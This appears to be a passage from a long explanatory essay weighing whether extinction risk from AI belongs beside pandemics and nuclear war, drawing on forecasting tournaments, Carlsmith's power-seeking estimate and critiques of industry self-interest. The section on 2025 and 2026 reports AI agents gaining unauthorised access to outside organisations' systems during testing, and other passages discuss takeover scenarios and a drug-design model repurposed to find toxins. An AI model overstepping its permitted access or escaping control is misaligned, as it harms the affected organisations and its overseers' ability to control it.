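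Pandemic risk is also easier to estimate than AI risk, because forecasters can count past pandemics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the teams most often put the historical chance of a disease killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. Several teams noted that this rate implies a roughly 20% to 24% chance by 2100. The participants then lowered that figure, mostly because medicine has improved, to a median of about 4% among experienced forecasters and 8% among specialists in biological risk. The two groups' medians differed by a factor of two even with centuries of records, and forecasters of AI risk have no such records to start from.

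The next four properties in the table matter most for regulation. Nuclear arms control works as well as it does partly because a bomb needs rare material that only large, conspicuous plants can make. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI, and OpenAI's 2023 proposal to track computing power relied on this similarity. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that existing tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Inspectors could therefore find a data centre without knowing what the models inside it can do.

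AI is closer to engineered disease than to nuclear war on these four properties. Vaccine laboratories use much of the equipment and knowledge that a weapons programme would need. Germs reproduce and software is easy to copy, so controlling the original does little once copies have spread. The treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectorate, which is a discouraging precedent for verifying an agreement on AI.

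Pandemics and nuclear war also differ from each other about as much as either differs from AI. A pandemic can begin without anyone deciding to start it, while a nuclear war requires a government to launch missiles. Since the Statement already groups these two very different dangers together, a difference between AI and nuclear weapons doesn't by itself refute it.

### Could the other two dangers cause extinction?

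Many specialists doubt that nuclear war or a natural pandemic could kill everyone. The tournament defined extinction slightly more loosely, as a fall in world population to below 5,000, but even that is very hard to reach. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive the explosions of a nuclear war and probably any nuclear winter that followed. Even the worst pandemic might miss some islands and isolated Amazonian tribes.

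*What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, the institute's account of its nuclear results, identifies uncertainty about nuclear winter as a major source of disagreement about extinction. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests, but researchers dispute how much smoke there would be and how long it would last. A later survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 experienced forecasters about a far less severe outcome, a nuclear catastrophe with at least 10 million deaths by 2045.

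AI may differ because it could be an opponent that looks for people who have escaped it, which a virus doesn't do. Astral Codex Ten suggests that participants may have given AI the highest odds of extinction because it "can deliberately hunt down survivors". Some participants were unconvinced, arguing that the logistics would be extremely difficult, that people would fight back, and that an AI would have little reason to devote the considerable resources needed to kill millions of people in remote places.

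### The estimates

The best-known figures are in Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). They are one philosopher's judgement after reviewing the evidence, and they cover roughly the next hundred years. Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That includes extinction and outcomes such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, so his figures should be somewhat higher than estimates of extinction alone.

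The tournament, held from June to October 2022, drew on more people: 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Participants made individual forecasts, then argued about them in teams and revised them. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so the institute paid participants partly for predicting the others' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. It also gave prizes for persuasive reasoning.

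The table shows Ord's figures beside the tournament's medians for 2100. "Specialists" are experts in the particular danger, and a "catastrophe" is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Ord's figures and the AI figures come from the institute's post with Hadshar, and the pathogen figures come from Williams.

| Danger | Ord, existential catastrophe | Specialists, extinction | Superforecasters, extinction | Specialists, catastrophe | Superforecasters, catastrophe |
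|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% | 12% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% | 8% | 4% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 0.85% | 1% |

The institute kept the pathogen questions in this table out of the main tournament because it feared that discussing them would give somebody dangerous ideas. Participants answered them in two surveys, one before the tournament and one after, without writing down their reasons. The figures here come from the second survey, which only seven specialists in biological risk completed. Twenty-nine specialists answered the question about extinction from AI.

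The comparison holds up fairly well for catastrophe. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, while specialists thought AI was about 1.5 times as likely as nuclear war to do so. The estimates for extinction are much further apart. Both groups thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause it. Superforecasters thought AI was about 30 times as likely to cause it as engineered and natural pathogens together, and specialists about three times. The specialists' median for extinction was higher for engineered pathogens than for nuclear war, which doesn't fit Williams's claim that every group ranked biological risk last of the three.

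The Statement compares extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war of any size, so the closest comparison is between the extinction column for AI and the catastrophe columns for the other two. Even on the sceptical group's figures, AI and nuclear war are about level in expected deaths. A 0.38% chance of losing all 8 billion people amounts to about 30 million deaths, and a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills exactly a tenth of humanity amounts to 32 million. With the specialists' figures, the totals are 240 million for AI and 64 million for nuclear war. These totals leave out AI disasters short of extinction and nuclear wars that kill more than a tenth of humanity, and they count only people alive today.

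The participants' spending choices support the same conclusion. In two surveys, the institute asked them how they would divide resources among different risks: an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. AI received the largest share every time except when superforecasters divided the $50 billion in the second survey, giving the most to nuclear risk and the second most to AI. Hadshar suggests that participants saw AI as underfunded at the margin, even though superforecasters thought it should get less than nuclear risk overall.

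### How far to trust the numbers

The median forecast for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the study, that four months of discussion did not move either group materially. The superforecasters' 1% is about twice the sum of their forecasts for the individual dangers covered in the tournament. They may have been allowing for other causes, or may have been unable to tell such small probabilities apart.

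The wording of a survey question can greatly change people's probability estimates. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed to a passage reporting that members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower when the question used odds (such as 1 in 10,000) instead of percentages. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised its staff, but expected it to be smaller for people used to thinking about probabilities. Nobody had yet tested that on the participants.

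The choice of experts may have pushed their figures up, because the institute recruited some of them from organisations that work on existential risk. According to a passage from the full report that another reader quoted in the same discussion, 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters had attended a meeting of effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted by Astral Codex Ten, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only some of the participants. The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower odds of disaster, which could mean either that the lower figures are better or that superforecasters know one another's opinions well.

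The tournament is also old by AI standards, having ended a month before ChatGPT came out. The institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, and most kept their estimates. Both groups had expected slower progress than actually occurred, especially the superforecasters. They had given a 2.3% chance that AI systems would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given 8.6%. AI systems did this in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

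These results don't show that the specialists are also right about extinction, since a person can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which reported the results, found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions settled so far and beliefs about long-term risk. Specialists and superforecasters also did about equally well across those questions, which covered climate technology and weapons as well as AI.

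The superforecasters' figures should probably be somewhat higher because of the underestimate. In a survey after the tournament, they raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. The 0.225% figure differs from the table's because it covers only those who answered the follow-up survey. No estimate here is precise enough to show whether AI or nuclear war is the greater danger.

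### The missing route to extinction

The professor of AI who criticised the Statement in Freethink wanted to know how AI could cause extinction before considering how likely it was. He went through the eight kinds of risk on the CAIS website, including manipulation of the news and support for oppressive governments. He could see how weaponisation might lead to extinction, though the website's example was chemical weapons, which are already banned. He thought the other risks were awful but couldn't see how they would cause human extinction. He said the people who made the claim should explain how, and complained that the Statement suggested no action for readers to take.

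Andrew Ng, a computer scientist known for his online courses, made a similar complaint a week after the release. In *Existential Risk?*, he wrote that he respected Hinton and Bengio but struggled to see how AI could pose "any meaningful risk" of extinction. He expected AI to do far more good than harm by improving healthcare and education and making cars safer. He also thought the fear resembled earlier panics over new technology, such as the belief that elevators caused brain fever, but he said he felt a duty to keep an open mind and planned to talk to people who disagreed.

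One reply is that a danger that is hard to picture isn't necessarily improbable. An amateur who plays a chess grandmaster can't say which move will end the game but can be fairly sure of losing. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from splitting atoms as "moonshine", and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon after reading a report of the remark. But the chess example assumes that a superhuman opponent exists and wants to win, and critics doubt both. Rutherford's mistake is also only one case, and people who worried about elevators couldn't explain how the harm would happen either.

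A better reply breaks the claim into steps that people can dispute. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this for power-seeking AI in a report that Hadshar summarises. He gave a 65% chance that people will be able to build capable AI systems that plan and understand their situation by 2070, and an 80% chance of strong incentives to do so. He gave 40% to such systems being much harder to build safely than to build in a form that looks attractive but seeks power, and 65% to some of them then causing serious damage, of perhaps more than $1 trillion. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so he multiplied them:

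0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.14

That is a 14% chance of very serious harm. Carlsmith put the chance of existential catastrophe at 5%, because some such disasters would not permanently disempower humanity. He later raised that estimate to more than 10%. The calculation doesn't specify the weapon or the victims, so it wouldn't satisfy the professor, but a critic can see where to object. For example, changing the 40% to 4% and keeping the rest lowers the 14% to 1.4%.

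Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found that disputes about existential risk from AI arise mainly from disagreement over this kind of step. They used AI models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast and compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones. For example, LeCun and the pessimistic computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how quickly more capable systems will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace, as they have with earlier technologies, while Yampolskiy thinks people may not get a second chance.

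The professor's complaint is stronger when it comes to deciding how to respond to the risk. A health agency can stockpile vaccines because it knows roughly how an outbreak works. Without knowing how AI could cause extinction, a government can still pay for general precautions, such as testing systems before release and ensuring people can shut them down, but it can't tell whether these would be enough.

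### Huw Price's low bar

Price (2023), one of the founders of the Cambridge centre for existential risk, argued in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible outcome is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, so even a small chance of a very large loss is enough to justify attention. Emergency rooms follow the same rule when they accept many false alarms about heart attacks to miss as few real ones as possible.

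Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in cold weather, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For a danger to the whole species, Price suggested the much stricter standard of commercial aviation. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the rate is roughly one accident in 10 million flights.

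The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is 38,000 times as high as Price's figure of 1 in 10 million. But their estimate covers most of a century, while his figure covers a single flight, and he called it a very crude upper bound. The comparison supports only the conclusion that even sceptical forecasters put the risk well above the level at which people ignore other dangers.

One objection is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI risk. Price answered that this was also true of the Challenger launch, since NASA had no large trials to draw on, and that decision-makers often have to rely on rough expert judgements. Another objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if a tiny chance of an enormous loss always counts, anyone can demand attention by inventing a large enough disaster. Price granted that this was reasonable, but replied that the claimed probabilities for AI are "very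 far from tiny".

That reply depends on taking the experts' probabilities seriously, and Price accepted that there are major figures on both sides. His argument therefore works against someone who dismisses the risk outright, but is much less useful for deciding how much to spend or which measures to choose. It also does little to settle whether AI belongs beside nuclear war in particular, because it would apply equally to an asteroid strike.

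### A weapon or a general technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as a special kind of danger and compare it with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, because businesses and public services have to reorganise around a new tool before it changes much. They argue that this leaves time to adapt, and that people can keep control through familiar means such as audits, limits on access and human oversight.

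Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust policies borrowed from nuclear non-proliferation. A bomb is built to cause harm, but a language model can write both fraudulent and honest emails, and often lacks the context to distinguish them. They would therefore put most defences where the harm occurs, for example in email filters, and make society more resilient instead of trying to confine AI to a few trusted companies. Confinement might increase the danger if everyone came to depend on the same few systems.

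This is probably the strongest objection to the comparison with nuclear war. It is weaker against the comparison with pandemics, since biology is also a general science with huge benefits, and governments prepare for dangerous uses of it without treating every laboratory as a weapons plant. Better hospitals and disease surveillance are also forms of resilience.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI abilities to grow faster than society can use them, so the fact that progress was faster than the 2022 forecasters expected doesn't refute them. A more serious problem is that they assume companies will give AI systems important powers only after the systems have proved reliable in less important work. Competition might lead companies to do so sooner.

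### Secrecy and fatalism

Even if the nuclear comparison were accurate, it could encourage the wrong response. People who hear that AI is like the bomb may decide that their country must build AI first, and in secret. In 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. Rendall and colleagues cite this as an example of an American belief that a race is already under way. Hendrycks had used the same nuclear history to argue for cooperation.

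Secrecy would make it harder for outside researchers to find faults in the systems. Fatalism is a related danger, because people who see the race as inevitable have little reason to support restraint. Rendall and colleagues think it would be a mistake to see it that way, since China doesn't yet appear determined to race to build AI far beyond human ability, and an American effort to win could provoke it to compete.

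They also say that the comparison with past arms races has a limit. Those races carried the risks of falling behind and of starting a war, and an AI race adds the risk that the winner loses control of what it has built. A nuclear bomb doesn't acquire goals of its own, so a government that thinks only of the Cold War could overlook this danger. Comparing AI with pandemics helps correct this, because no country wins an outbreak and countries fight disease partly by sharing data.

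### What changed in 2025 and 2026

When the Statement appeared, the case that AI posed a danger on this scale rested mostly on argument and extrapolation. Since then, developers have reported more specific hazards. In 2026 Anthropic said that one of its strongest models, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, though the company judged that the model hadn't crossed its threshold for creating novel ones. OpenAI placed a model in the highest cyber risk category of its safety framework for the first time. The companies were assessing their own products, but their reports partly address the complaint that nobody had described how AI might do serious harm.

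During security tests that year, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) from both OpenAI and Anthropic also gained unauthorised access to the systems of outside organisations. The incidents were small in scale, but the agents were pursuing a task by means their makers hadn't approved. Because the incidents happened during testing, they count against the assumption that nothing serious can go wrong until a company has decided to trust a system with important work.

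The incidents fell far short of threatening human extinction. The companies discovered the intrusions, investigated them and took steps to contain their systems. To threaten humanity, an AI system would have to stay out of control for much longer, gain the physical means to kill people on a vast scale, and defeat everyone who tried to stop it. The incidents make the early steps of this scenario more credible, but the later steps remain as speculative as before.

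### Why the dangers overlap

The Bulletin's Mecklin had already called technologies such as AI a "threat multiplier" for nuclear weapons, and AI could make pandemics more likely too. Swoboda and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system built to design medicines and had it search for poisons instead. It produced thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. Chemicals aren't contagious, but Swoboda and colleagues think similar methods could help someone design a more deadly or transmissible germ. Language models could also give expert advice to people who lack training, and making DNA to order is becoming cheaper.

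Participants in the 2022 tournament disagreed about how hard it would be to engineer such a germ. Many also doubted that states or terrorists would want one, because nobody can control whom a disease infects. That wouldn't deter someone who wanted to kill indiscriminately. Williams noticed that specialists gave much higher odds of a biological disaster than superforecasters did, although the two groups gave fairly similar forecasts for laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons. This may be because some specialists were thinking of a route the questions left out, such as an AI deliberately releasing a pathogen. AI may also lower the risk by speeding up vaccine design or spotting outbreaks sooner.

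AI could make nuclear war more likely by leaving leaders less time to decide in a crisis, or by making a government fear that a rival could find its submarines. Rendall and colleagues note that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even from very advanced AI. But a government that merely feared losing its weapons might still fire them early.

Because of this overlap, adding the three probabilities together would count some of the risk twice. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 3% chance of causing extinction and engineered disease a 1% chance, and half of the disease risk comes from people using AI, which the 3% already includes. The total is 3.5%, not 4%. The overlap also means that some precautions work against more than one danger. A vaccine against an engineered virus would work just as well if people had used AI to design the virus.

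## Was the Statement self-interested, or a distraction from present harms?

Some critics accused AI companies of using the Statement to advertise their products or to win rules that suited them. Others said that talk of extinction drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming. The same people often made both charges, but each can be true without the other. A company can profit from an accurate warning, and a warning from a professor with nothing to gain can still draw attention away from other problems.

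### Extinction as advertising

The Atlantic published the best-known version of the charge of self-interest three days after the Statement's release. In *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*, Wong (2023) argued that people who fear extinction assume AI is destined to become terrifyingly capable, which makes their fear a "tacit advertisement" for the companies building it. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told him that the warning makes the product seem "so powerful it might eliminate humanity". Undark applied the same reasoning to governments, arguing that American politicians who believe the warning may decide they can't let China develop such AI first.

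At RightsCon, a digital rights conference in Costa Rica that June, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru said the warnings came from "literally the same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies" (Ryan-Mosley, 2023, *It's time to talk about the real AI risks*). Gebru, who says Google fired her for raising concerns about the technology, also asked why anyone took Hinton seriously, when a few months earlier he had compared GPT-4 to a butterfly.

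Her remark about money fits investors and executives, but not most of the people who signed. Hinton had given up his job at Google, and a scientist who changes his mind after seeing a stronger system may have learned something from it. Even Altman doesn't fit the idea that executives invented the danger to sell chatbots very well, because, as Wong acknowledged, he had written about it before OpenAI existed. Bender replied by asking, as Goudarzi had, why the executives were still building AI.

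It is also unclear whether the warnings worked as advertising. Swoboda and colleagues note that funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew nearly eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion. They found no evidence that talk of extinction caused this, and think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. If warning of extinction were good marketing, more companies would presumably do it. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the Statement, but the chief executives of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia have mostly dismissed or played down the danger.

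Part of Wong's case was a technical judgement that has held up poorly. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, told him that newer models were "just more data and parameters", with no fundamental change in how they worked. Two years later AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which suggests that predictions of very powerful AI were not only hype.

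Companies can also change their tone. Gizmodo called the early warnings as much a sales tactic as an earnest prediction, and later observed that executives were now telling everyone to calm down. It cited Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who criticised some of the public conversation about AI after at least one attack on Altman's home. The warnings may have stopped being useful to the company, but Lehane may also have wanted calmer language because a colleague's house had been attacked.

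### How regulatory capture works

Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules meant to restrain them so that the rules serve their own interests. It can begin with a reasonable public worry. Legislators want to act but know little about the technology, so they consult the largest firms, which employ most of the experts. Those firms recommend rules they can accept, such as a licence for powerful models. The agency that issues the licences then hires people from the industry, because few others understand the technology, and the same firms help write the next set of rules.

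The rules can help large firms even if they apply equally to everyone. Suppose the audits and lawyers needed for a licence cost $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $2 billion would spend 1% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend all of it. Similarly, when Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, backed the 2009 law that put tobacco under federal regulators, its rivals complained that limits on advertising would protect its lead.

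Whittaker told Wong that calls for a new AI agency were "an attempt at regulatory sabotage", because the companies would make the agency ineffective. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, added that an agency would take decades to set up, and that AI might be too entrenched to regulate by then. Wong compared these calls to earlier requests for regulation from technology executives. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that he would welcome "the right regulation" for Facebook. Sam Bankman-Fried asked for clear rules on cryptocurrency in early 2022, and police arrested him for fraud before the end of the year.

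Critics who suspect the companies of wanting both a licence that shuts out start-ups and an agency that enforces hardly any rules need different evidence for each, because the first is too much regulation and the second is too little.

### Testing the capture charge

University staff were the largest group of signatories, and few of them would gain from a licence that kept start-ups out. Swoboda and colleagues make a similar point, and add that powerful industries have usually played down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy companies did. Wong had compared AI companies with those same industries, saying that they asked to be regulated to avoid blame. Philip Morris has at different times played down the dangers of its products and asked to be regulated, so the history of tobacco doesn't settle which comparison is better.

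The sincerity of the academics who signed also doesn't rule out regulatory capture. The economist Bruce Yandle described American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays as the work of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the shops were shut. Professors who fear extinction could likewise lend respectability to companies with other aims. In this analogy, Bengio, who told Wong that humanity may have only one chance to get this right, would be a Baptist.

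The Statement offers little to those who would profit from regulation. It proposes no licence, agency or exemption, so any regulatory capture would have to come later, when someone wrote a rule. But it also leaves the details to whoever takes part in policy discussions, and the executives were already taking part. Wong called Altman's Senate testimony and the chief executives' meeting with Biden "an early glimpse of regulatory capture".

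The companies' conduct is better evidence for the critics. A few days after asking the Senate for regulation in May 2023, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI could "cease operating" in the European Union if the bloc's AI rules were too strict. After a backlash, he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. Wong also reported that the companies had spent many millions of dollars lobbying Congress in the first three months of 2023, though the larger ones lobby on many subjects besides AI.

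The clearest later test was Senate Bill 1047, a California proposal of 2024 that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI and much of the technology industry opposed it, although OpenAI's chief executive had signed a warning about the same kind of danger. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, partly because he feared it would burden the state's AI companies. OpenAI's opposition supports the suspicion that signing required little of the signatories. The episode gives little support to the theory that large firms wanted heavy rules to keep out small ones, since large firms fought this bill.

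The same bill counts against the view that the Statement was an industry project. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, and Hinton and Bengio publicly supported it. The Statement's organisers and its two most prominent scientific signatories therefore took the opposite side from OpenAI once a specific law was proposed.

### The harms that critics wanted to discuss

*AI Risks*, an essay published on Schneier's blog in October 2023, described the public warnings about AI as "battles among deeply divided factions". Some people feared the far future, some were alarmed by chatbots and deepfakes already in use, and some wanted business revenue. The charge of distraction came mostly from the second group.

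Frederike Kaltheuner, who directed work on technology at Human Rights Watch, suggested starting from AI's known risks instead of speculating about future ones. "Whose extinction?" she asked Ryan-Mosley, saying that historically marginalised people were already being harmed. She found the talk of humanity's future "a bit cynical". Ryan-Mosley's evidence included algorithms that discriminate when they score people for the risk of welfare fraud, and facial recognition that is less accurate on darker-skinned women. Gebru added that low-paid workers who moderated ChatGPT's output had developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Kaltheuner was especially worried about companies using chatbots for mental health therapy, a use they were not designed for.

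Many of these problems have fairly ordinary remedies. Wong's interviewees suggested making companies publish how they train their models, holding companies liable for false medical advice, and enforcing existing law. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs a group opposed to mass surveillance, argued that an algorithm that targets Black customers violates civil rights just as a shop doing the same would. Raji complained that the "sci-fi narrative" about AI drew people away from work they could start immediately.

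The journal Nature made the charge in a June 2023 editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", to which Price later replied. Swoboda and colleagues summarise the editorial as arguing that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation, and that such talk also lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

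Academics made similar arguments. In The Conversation, which publishes articles by researchers, AI specialists called superhuman AI speculative and wanted more attention to the systems already making decisions about jobs and social media. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on the day of the release, that history gives more reason to fear the people who control a technology than the technology itself. On this view, the extinction warning does harm if it persuades governments to trust a few companies with the most powerful systems.

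The writer Émile P. Torres thought the list of signatories showed whose lives counted. HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023) quotes Torres's argument that extinction would affect the elite, while lesser risks that harm marginalised people "don't get signatures like this". This is a little unfair, because the Pause letter had raised propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, and it collected far more signatures than the Statement. But Torres is still right that marginalised groups lose if money goes to hypothetical disasters while their own problems remain unsolved.

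### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and Torres also offered an explanation of why wealthy technologists think so much about extinction. In 2023 they coined the term TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism, according to *TESCREAL*, a page on the site of Gebru's research institute, DAIR.

Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond their biological limits. Extropianism is an especially optimistic branch of transhumanism. Singularitarians expect superhuman AI to transform civilisation abruptly. Cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through space. The rationalists here are the community around LessWrong, who try to reason better and have long worried about AI. Longtermists hold that improving the far future is one of the most important moral tasks.

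Gebru and Torres trace these ideas to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that its discriminatory attitudes survive among people trying to build artificial general intelligence, and that those people use the language of safety "to evade accountability". They recommend building systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test, instead of one system meant to do everything.

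Longtermism has the most direct link to the Statement. Someone who counts trillions of possible future people will think extinction is incomparably worse than any injustice to people alive now, because it would prevent all those lives. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, a Salon essay published twelve days after the Statement, Torres (2023) therefore claimed that leading figures in AI who talk about extinction aren't really concerned with actual humans.

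This describes some of the signatories well. Ray Kurzweil, probably the most famous singularitarian, signed, and effective altruists have paid for much of the research on extinction risk. But it doesn't fit McKibben, who wrote a book, *Enough*, against using technology to enhance human beings. People can also object to the death of everyone now alive without holding a theory about trillions of future people. The history of an idea can explain why certain people took it up early, but whether AI could kill everyone depends on the technology itself.

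### Hendrycks's reply

Hendrycks answered the charge that the Statement distracted from present harms on the day of its release. He wrote that societies can manage several risks at once, "not 'either/or' but 'yes/and'". He listed systemic bias, misinformation, malicious use, cyberattacks and weaponisation as also important and urgent.

The following week the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) endorsed several proposals from people who work on present harms. Two came from the AI Now Institute, a research group that Whittaker had co-founded. One would make developers legally liable for harm their systems cause, from copyright infringement to help with chemical weapons. The other would let people override automated decisions that might do harm. CAIS argued that both would also reduce the larger dangers, since a system that acts without oversight could amplify bias or pursue goals of its own.

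These examples show that some policies serve both causes. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in TIME, Brauner and Chan (2023) likewise argued that worrying about doomsday was no reason to stop talking about present harms. But endorsing a policy in a newsletter takes little effort. A legislative committee with time for ten hearings on AI must choose its topics, and each hearing on rogue systems leaves one fewer for other topics.

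### The survey experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and the second had equal numbers of Americans and Britons.

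Participants in each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

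The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the ratings, compared with the control group. A positive number means more concern.

| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12, uncertain |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, uncertain |
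| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, uncertain |

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of existential harm, by about a quarter of a point. In the first experiment, they also raised concern about AI's capability to cause immediate harm, whereas a distraction would have lowered it. In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

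The main evidence for a distraction effect is the May result for impact, a fall of 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. If real, the effect would be modest. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if none were true, about three would pass the usual 5% test by chance. After they corrected for this, the May result just missed the threshold, and the larger experiment in June did not replicate it.

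The experiments are fairly strong evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make ordinary people forget about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about the effects of months of exposure. The rating scales also let people give every danger a high score, but a government with a limited budget can't give every danger high priority. The University of Zurich quoted Hoes's conclusion that attention to long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of present problems.

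Extinction may in any case compete poorly with other harms for public concern. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that harms close to home, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise concern about AI more effectively. Some of the researchers work for groups that campaign on AI, so they had a practical interest in learning which messages raise concern.

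*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result weakens the case that individuals are distracted from present harms, but says it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

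### Money and legislative time

According to Swoboda and colleagues, the distraction argument must assume that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, allows companies to turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. It must also assume that these effects take attention away from present harms. The researchers examined whether each effect had happened and whether talk of extinction had caused it, and they found little support for most of them.

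Laws provide some of their best evidence. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, issued five months after the Statement, dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses as well as larger dangers. In California in 2024, Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which was aimed at catastrophic risks.

Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is a better example for the critics. Three of its four round-tables on risk covered subjects connected with extinction, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers had said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues compare this to a climate summit that leaves habitat loss to others. The comparison is reasonable only if those bodies are actually dealing with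 bias and misinformation.

Grants also show no sudden loss of funding for work on AI's present harms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023. It gave Gebru's institute a three-year grant of $1 million in 2021 and a two-year grant of $1.1 million in August 2023. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

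Donors may have planned those grants long before the Statement, and funding for present harms can rise while its share of the total falls. Suppose spending on present harms grows from $10 million to $15 million while spending on extinction risk grows from $10 million to $40 million. Groups working on present harms then have more money, but their share has dropped from half to about 27%. They have lost funding only if donors would otherwise have given them part of the extra $30 million that went to extinction risk, and nobody has measured that.

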